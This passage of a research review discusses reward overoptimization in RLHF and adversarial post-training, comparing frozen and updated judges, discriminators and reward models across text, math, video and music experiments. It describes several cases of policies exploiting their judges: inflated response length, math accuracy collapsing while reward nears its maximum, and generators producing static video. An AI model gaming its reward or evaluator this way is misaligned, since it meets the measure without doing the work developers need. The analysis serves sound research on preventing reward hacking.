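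- In the frozen run, the researchers paused the student and trained a discriminator for two epochs to distinguish its responses from the teacher's. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student to raise its score.
- In the co-trained run, the discriminator had already been learning during the student's first epoch. For two more epochs, every batch updated both networks.

After about 300 steps, the student in the frozen run began to write extremely long responses, of up to 1,300 tokens. The length limit was 1,536 tokens, and the teacher's responses averaged 329 on test prompts from the same source. The co-trained run remained stable to the end. A full run took about 2,400 steps, of which roughly 1,600 were adversarial, about five times as many as the frozen run completed before its responses became so long.

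The long responses were more likely caused by errors in the discriminator's scores than by overshoot. Students trained only to imitate the teacher averaged 318 to 329 tokens on those test prompts, almost the same as the teacher, so an accurate discriminator would probably not have favored longer responses in general. Overshoot is still possible if the teacher wrote very long responses slightly more often than the student did, since the KL penalty weight was only 0.001.

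The two discriminators were also trained differently. The frozen one was trained for two epochs on the output of one fixed student, while the co-trained one was trained on the output of a changing student from the beginning. The co-trained discriminator may therefore have learned more general differences between student and teacher, apart from any benefit of being up to date. Saving a copy of it partway through and training a student against that fixed copy would help separate the two effects.

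Co-training did not eliminate the growth in length. On the same test prompts, the five co-trained students averaged between 372 and 439 tokens, which is 13% to 33% more than the teacher. Chi and colleagues say that co-trained students keep the original models' typical response lengths. This is roughly true on the three other test sets, but on this one the original models averaged only 322 to 345 tokens. Length is easy for a discriminator to detect, so it is surprising that the discriminator did not push the students back toward the teacher's length.

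The researchers saved a checkpoint of each student every 50 steps and, for each experiment, reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length. The published quality scores therefore belong to students that had passed a check on length, so updating the discriminator was not the only safeguard. This selection does not affect the comparison of the two runs over time. In almost all comparisons with the original model or an imitation-trained one, human evaluators also preferred the selected co-trained student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

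### A judge of math answers

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and updated judges on math problems, where accuracy is easy to measure. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 problems. The judge, also with 1.5 billion parameters, read the problem, the correct answer and the trained model's response, then estimated the probability that the response was correct. In a third kind of run, they replaced the judge with Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. The table gives accuracy in percent, with averages over five benchmarks.

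| Source of reward | Qwen, MATH500 benchmark | Qwen, average | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.63 | 54.93 | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify | 57.55 | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Frozen judge | 29.70 | 38.91 | 24.80 |
| Updated judge | 58.05 | 58.02 | 42.69 |

With the frozen judge, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 first rose to 58%. Around step 120 it dropped below 52%, just as the average reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. Accuracy ended at 29.70%, which suggests that the decline continued. With the updated judge, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

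Hong and colleagues updated the judge at every training step with new pairs of responses. For each problem, they picked a response that the current policy had written and Math-Verify had accepted. A language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirmed that the new answer was wrong. The judge then learned to score the original above the rewrite. The two versions presumably had similar styles, so any stylistic trick the policy had learned would appear in both and could not help the judge tell them apart.

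The judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed around 89.7% throughout these updates. A judge can therefore become much harder to exploit without becoming noticeably better on ordinary responses. We would expect this from premise 6 if the important errors are the ones the judge makes on the current policy's text.

The Math-Verify runs, however, are evidence against the premise. The program never changed, yet the policies trained on it did not collapse and finished within about half a percentage point of those trained with the updated judge. Math-Verify was not especially accurate. In a separate test, it rejected 204 of 549 correct responses, but only 15 of the 360 responses it accepted were wrong. A fixed judge is dangerous when it gives high scores to bad responses. Rejecting correct responses wastes training signal but gives the policy nothing to exploit.

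In this comparison, the updated judge also had information that the frozen one lacked, because Math-Verify kept supplying labels during training. The method works only while the policy still produces correct responses. If Math-Verify accepts none of the responses to a problem, the judge has no pair to learn from, so the updates have to begin before an exploit takes over.

### The predicted gain from repeated rounds

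Updating a reward model at every step is impractical when people supply the labels. Developers can instead work in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, training a new reward model and optimizing the policy again. The 2022 scaling law for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d) with d = √KL, gives an estimate of how much this should help. Divide the distance d into k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model for each. Assume that every reward model has the same α and β, and that the distances add up. The second assumption is reasonable because, without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Each round then gains

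(d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)]

and k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The first term is the gain from a single run, so βd log k is the benefit of retraining. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run peaked at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. Covering that distance in four rounds adds about 1.88, for a total of 3.24. With k rounds, the policy can also go k times as far before its quality declines, and its peak gain is k times as large. Four rounds would peak at d = 10.9, or about 118 nats, with a gain of 5.4.

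The formula cannot hold for very large k, since it would allow unlimited gains from ever more frequent retraining. If there were many short rounds, each would also stay near d = 0, where the law is least reliable. Retraining leaves the α term unchanged, so it does not reduce the harm from ordinary noise in the scores.

### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. In each round, this model labeled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million in most experiments. Each round included 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty.

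The most successful version trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, then restarted the policy from its original state. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Every version Wolf and colleagues tried still showed slight overoptimization after the fourth.

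Pooling the comparisons gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, and more data would help even if it were not fresh. But another version trained each reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, so the amount of data never grew. That version also avoided the collapse seen in the first round, which is good evidence that fresh data itself helps. Pooling still gave better results, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Measuring how much of that advantage came from quantity would require a reward model trained on the larger number of comparisons, all from the starting policy.

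Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far worked about as well as using only the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

These experiments do not directly test the formula, which assumes that each round is short and continues from where the last one stopped. Wolf and colleagues tried continuing from the latest policy, and this version performed worst. Each round was a full-length run, so the policy was already overoptimized by the time it got a new reward model. In the third and fourth rounds, its average gold score never rose above zero. Starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last policies produced steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

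Correcting the judge therefore does not automatically repair the policy. Wolf and colleagues note that long optimization had made the policy's outputs less varied. Such a policy rarely samples the better responses that the new reward model would reinforce, and a collapsed generator has the same problem. A fairer test of the formula would end each round before the gold score peaks. The experiments still give reason to doubt that the coefficients are constant, because the curve improved from round to round even when the policy restarted from the same point.

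### Collapse with an updated judge

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that continual updates to a reward model did not prevent a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator from exploiting it, which suggests that being fixed is not the only reason a judge can be exploited. The reward model scores partly denoised videos in the generator's internal representation. Unlike text, this representation is continuous, so the judge's gradient can pass directly to the generator. This probably lets a generator find the judge's errors faster than a language model can by sampling responses.

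With a frozen reward model, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 in 1,000 steps, while an automatic measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos at 0.75 on average and real ones at 0.55.

The researchers then kept retraining the reward model on the generator's latest samples throughout training. A simple version of this method also collapsed, as the table shows. The last column is the average of six automatic quality measures, including the one for motion.

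| Training | Step | Motion | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 68.06 | 81.38 |
| Updated judge, higher learning rate | 350 | 83.72 | 82.01 |
| Updated judge, higher learning rate | 450 | 16.67 | 71.88 |
| Updated judge, lower learning rate | 300 | 89.67 | 83.60 |
| Updated judge, lower learning rate | 750 | 19.44 | 73.42 |
| Updated judge, revised generator objective | 600 | 86.72 | 84.05 |

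A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. The stable version in the last row differs from the simple one only in the generator's objective. The simple objective pushes every video toward a fixed high score. The revised one stops pushing once a generated video scores as well as a real video for the same prompt, and it adds terms that keep the generator close to real videos. The stable result comes from step 600, by which point this version had outlasted the run with the higher learning rate, but the table does not show whether it would have lasted to step 750.

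Premise 6 is therefore too strong. Math-Verify and most of the frozen Atari reward models show that a judge can stay fixed without being exploited, and the simple version of Su and colleagues' method shows that updating a judge does not always prevent exploitation. Exploitation happens because judges give high scores to some bad outputs. Freezing the judge makes those errors permanent, while updating it gives developers a chance to correct them before the policy exploits them heavily. In the video experiment, training also needed an attainable target and some restraint on the generator.

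### Keeping two networks in balance

Co-training could also bring back two old problems of text GANs, discriminator dominance and cycling. Additional experiments by Chi and colleagues suggest that imbalance still does harm, though much less than before. The table shows GPT-4o's scores for 7-billion-parameter students.

| Training | Main test set | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
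| Full method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warmup for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warmup for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Discriminator with 14 billion parameters | 50.5 | 49.9 |

Without the student's warmup, its responses were so different from the teacher's that the discriminator could easily tell them apart. Chi and colleagues blame this for the lower scores. Without the discriminator's warmup, the student had already learned from the teacher, but the discriminator had not yet learned to tell their responses apart, so its scores contained little information and the student hardly improved. Skipping either warmup lowered performance by one or two points, whereas early text GANs often failed to learn at all without pretraining.

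A larger discriminator did not help either. Increasing the discriminator from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score on the main test set from 48.9 to 47.8, though the drop was much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter student. In the 2022 scaling experiments, by contrast, larger reward models allowed larger gains. A larger reward model can predict the same preferences more accurately, whereas a larger discriminator may recognize the student's text so well that the student can rarely fool it.

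Developers can also control the balance by choosing when to update the discriminator. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), Wu, Brade and colleagues trained a model to accompany a live melody with chords. Its main reward came from frozen models that scored how well the chords fit the melody. Trained on this reward and a few rules, the model tended to repeat simple chords that fit almost any melody. The researchers therefore added a reward from a discriminator that learned to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs.

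For the first 200 steps, the discriminator received one update for every five policy updates. After that, it was updated only when the policy was fooling it, that is, when the adversarial reward, −log(1 − D), averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence is real, so a reward of 1 corresponds to a D of about 63%.

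This rule led to 27 discriminator updates during the last 800 policy updates, or about one for every 30. The discriminator was frozen for most of the run, yet training remained stable. By contrast, Su and colleagues updated their reward model up to ten times for each generator update, though they retrained only a small part of the network. Evidently no single ratio is correct, but it seems to matter that corrections arrive before the policy has moved far into text, or music, that the judge misrates.

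Co-training increased variety in the music experiment, although early text GANs had tended to lose it. On test melodies, the effective number of chord patterns rose from 20.8 without the discriminator to 26.6 with it, close to the 27.9 of real accompaniments. The chords also fit the melody slightly better. Here the frozen rewards had reduced variety, and the discriminator counteracted this because real songs are less repetitive.

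However, the discriminator was not sufficient by itself. When Wu and colleagues removed the rules, the policy learned to write invalid sequences that broke the required chord format, even though the discriminator was still learning. This does not prove that the policy fooled the discriminator, because the frozen rewards may have scored these sequences highly enough to outweigh a low score from the discriminator. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences brought back most of the performance.

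Some loss of variety may still occur when a discriminator supplies the only reward. Chi and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem in which the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could represent only one. Imitation spread the student's probability across all the possible outputs, whereas adversarial training concentrated it around the peaks the student could reach. They consider this an advantage for a small student because it avoids the poor outputs between the teacher's peaks, but it would be a disadvantage for a developer who wants variety.

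### Remembering old mistakes

A co-trained discriminator that trains only on the student's latest responses may also lose the ability to recognize a mistake the student has stopped making, and the student can then start making it again.

Ma and colleagues tested a remedy they call persistent negatives. They kept a pool of 4,096 recent pairs, each containing a teacher response and a student response to the same prompt, and drew half of every discriminator batch from it. The old pairs replaced new ones, so the discriminator trained on the same number of examples as before. The student still learned only from its latest responses.

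Mixing in older responses makes the discriminator react less to sudden changes in the student. In the earlier example, where the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the student 20%, an ideal discriminator scores A 2.77 higher. If the student gave A half the time in the older responses, an ideal discriminator trained on an equal mixture of old and new responses scores A only 2.01 higher, so training still pushes the student toward A, but less abruptly.

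The discriminator was also steadier with persistent negatives. Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the teacher's response above the student's newest one. Guessing would give 50%, and a lower rate means the discriminator scored the student's response higher more often than not. Over 748 updates, the rate fell below 50% six times with the standard method, reaching a low of 41.4%, and once with persistent negatives, at 46.1%. These counts come from one run of each method. Each discriminator was trained against its own student, so the difference could also reflect changes in the students.

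The effect on quality has broader support. Two student models averaged 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher across four test sets than with the standard method, depending on the student and which of three language models scored it. Scores were higher in all 24 combinations of student, scorer and test set, though these are not independent tests. In the 2020 ColdGAN experiments, mixing in old text made almost no difference, but it replaced only 1% of the discriminator's examples.

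Even with the standard method, the discriminator was right an average of 89% of the time, so the students never came close to matching the teacher. They still improved, which is encouraging because early generators did badly against highly accurate discriminators. One reason may be that the optimizer rescales the scores for each prompt, so the student can still learn from small differences among responses that the discriminator has mostly rejected. Pretrained discriminators may also rank those responses more sensibly.

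Keeping old responses in the pool also has a drawback, because it moves the point at which training would stop. Suppose the student matches the teacher and gives A 80% of the time, but the pooled responses contain A only 70% of the time. The discriminator's mixture then contains A 75% of the time, and an ideal score still favors A by 0.29. The student would keep giving A more often, beyond the teacher's rate, until A made up 80% of the pool. Ma and colleagues' pool held only about 16 steps of history, so this error was probably small.

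### What the new labels tell the judge

An update can correct a judge's error only if the new labels identify it. When people compare two responses from the current policy, they can mark an exploit as worse and recognize a real improvement. A discriminator's labels are cruder because they mark every response from the student as worse than the teacher's, regardless of quality.

The cruder labels have a practical advantage, because nobody has to notice the exploit. Once a student starts writing responses that the teacher would not write, those responses enter the discriminator's training data as examples to score low. This can happen at every step and takes no human time, whereas new human comparisons take much longer to collect. Su and colleagues argue that methods that depend on new comparisons could not have kept up with their video generator, which moved beyond its reward model's training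 data within a few hundred updates.

However, a discriminator also penalizes good answers that the student gives more often than the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives an excellent kind of answer 1% of the time, and the student learns to give it 10% of the time. An ideal discriminator now scores it log 10, or 2.3 points, lower than answers that both give equally often. Fresh human comparisons would keep its score high. Updating a discriminator therefore prevents exploitation partly by preventing any departure from the teacher, which doesn't help developers who want a model to do better than its examples.

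Other methods combine features of both. In *Cooper*, the preferred response in each new pair always comes from the policy, and a program has checked that its answer is correct. The judge can therefore adapt to the current policy without learning to reject it. Su and colleagues warn that a judge trained only on real and generated videos learns to recognize "realness" instead of quality. They added pairs of real videos in which one was worse, for example because it was static, so that the judge also had to learn what makes a real video good. Adv-RM retrains reward models adversarially, but it labels the policy's output as worse only when a search has found it to be an error, and it does not change the labels on ordinary responses.

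New human labels can also repeat earlier mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues compared human labels with labels generated from the true game score, and the human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward those movements themselves, which trapped agents in repetitive behavior that achieved nothing. Annotators kept supplying new labels throughout training, but these labels reflected the same preference.

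Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not show this problem, because the model that labeled the responses also defined the gold score, so its labels were correct by definition. Repeated rounds of human labeling should quickly correct a reward model that favors nonsense, since people recognize nonsense at once. Human labeling is less likely to correct a preference for lists, because people mostly share it.
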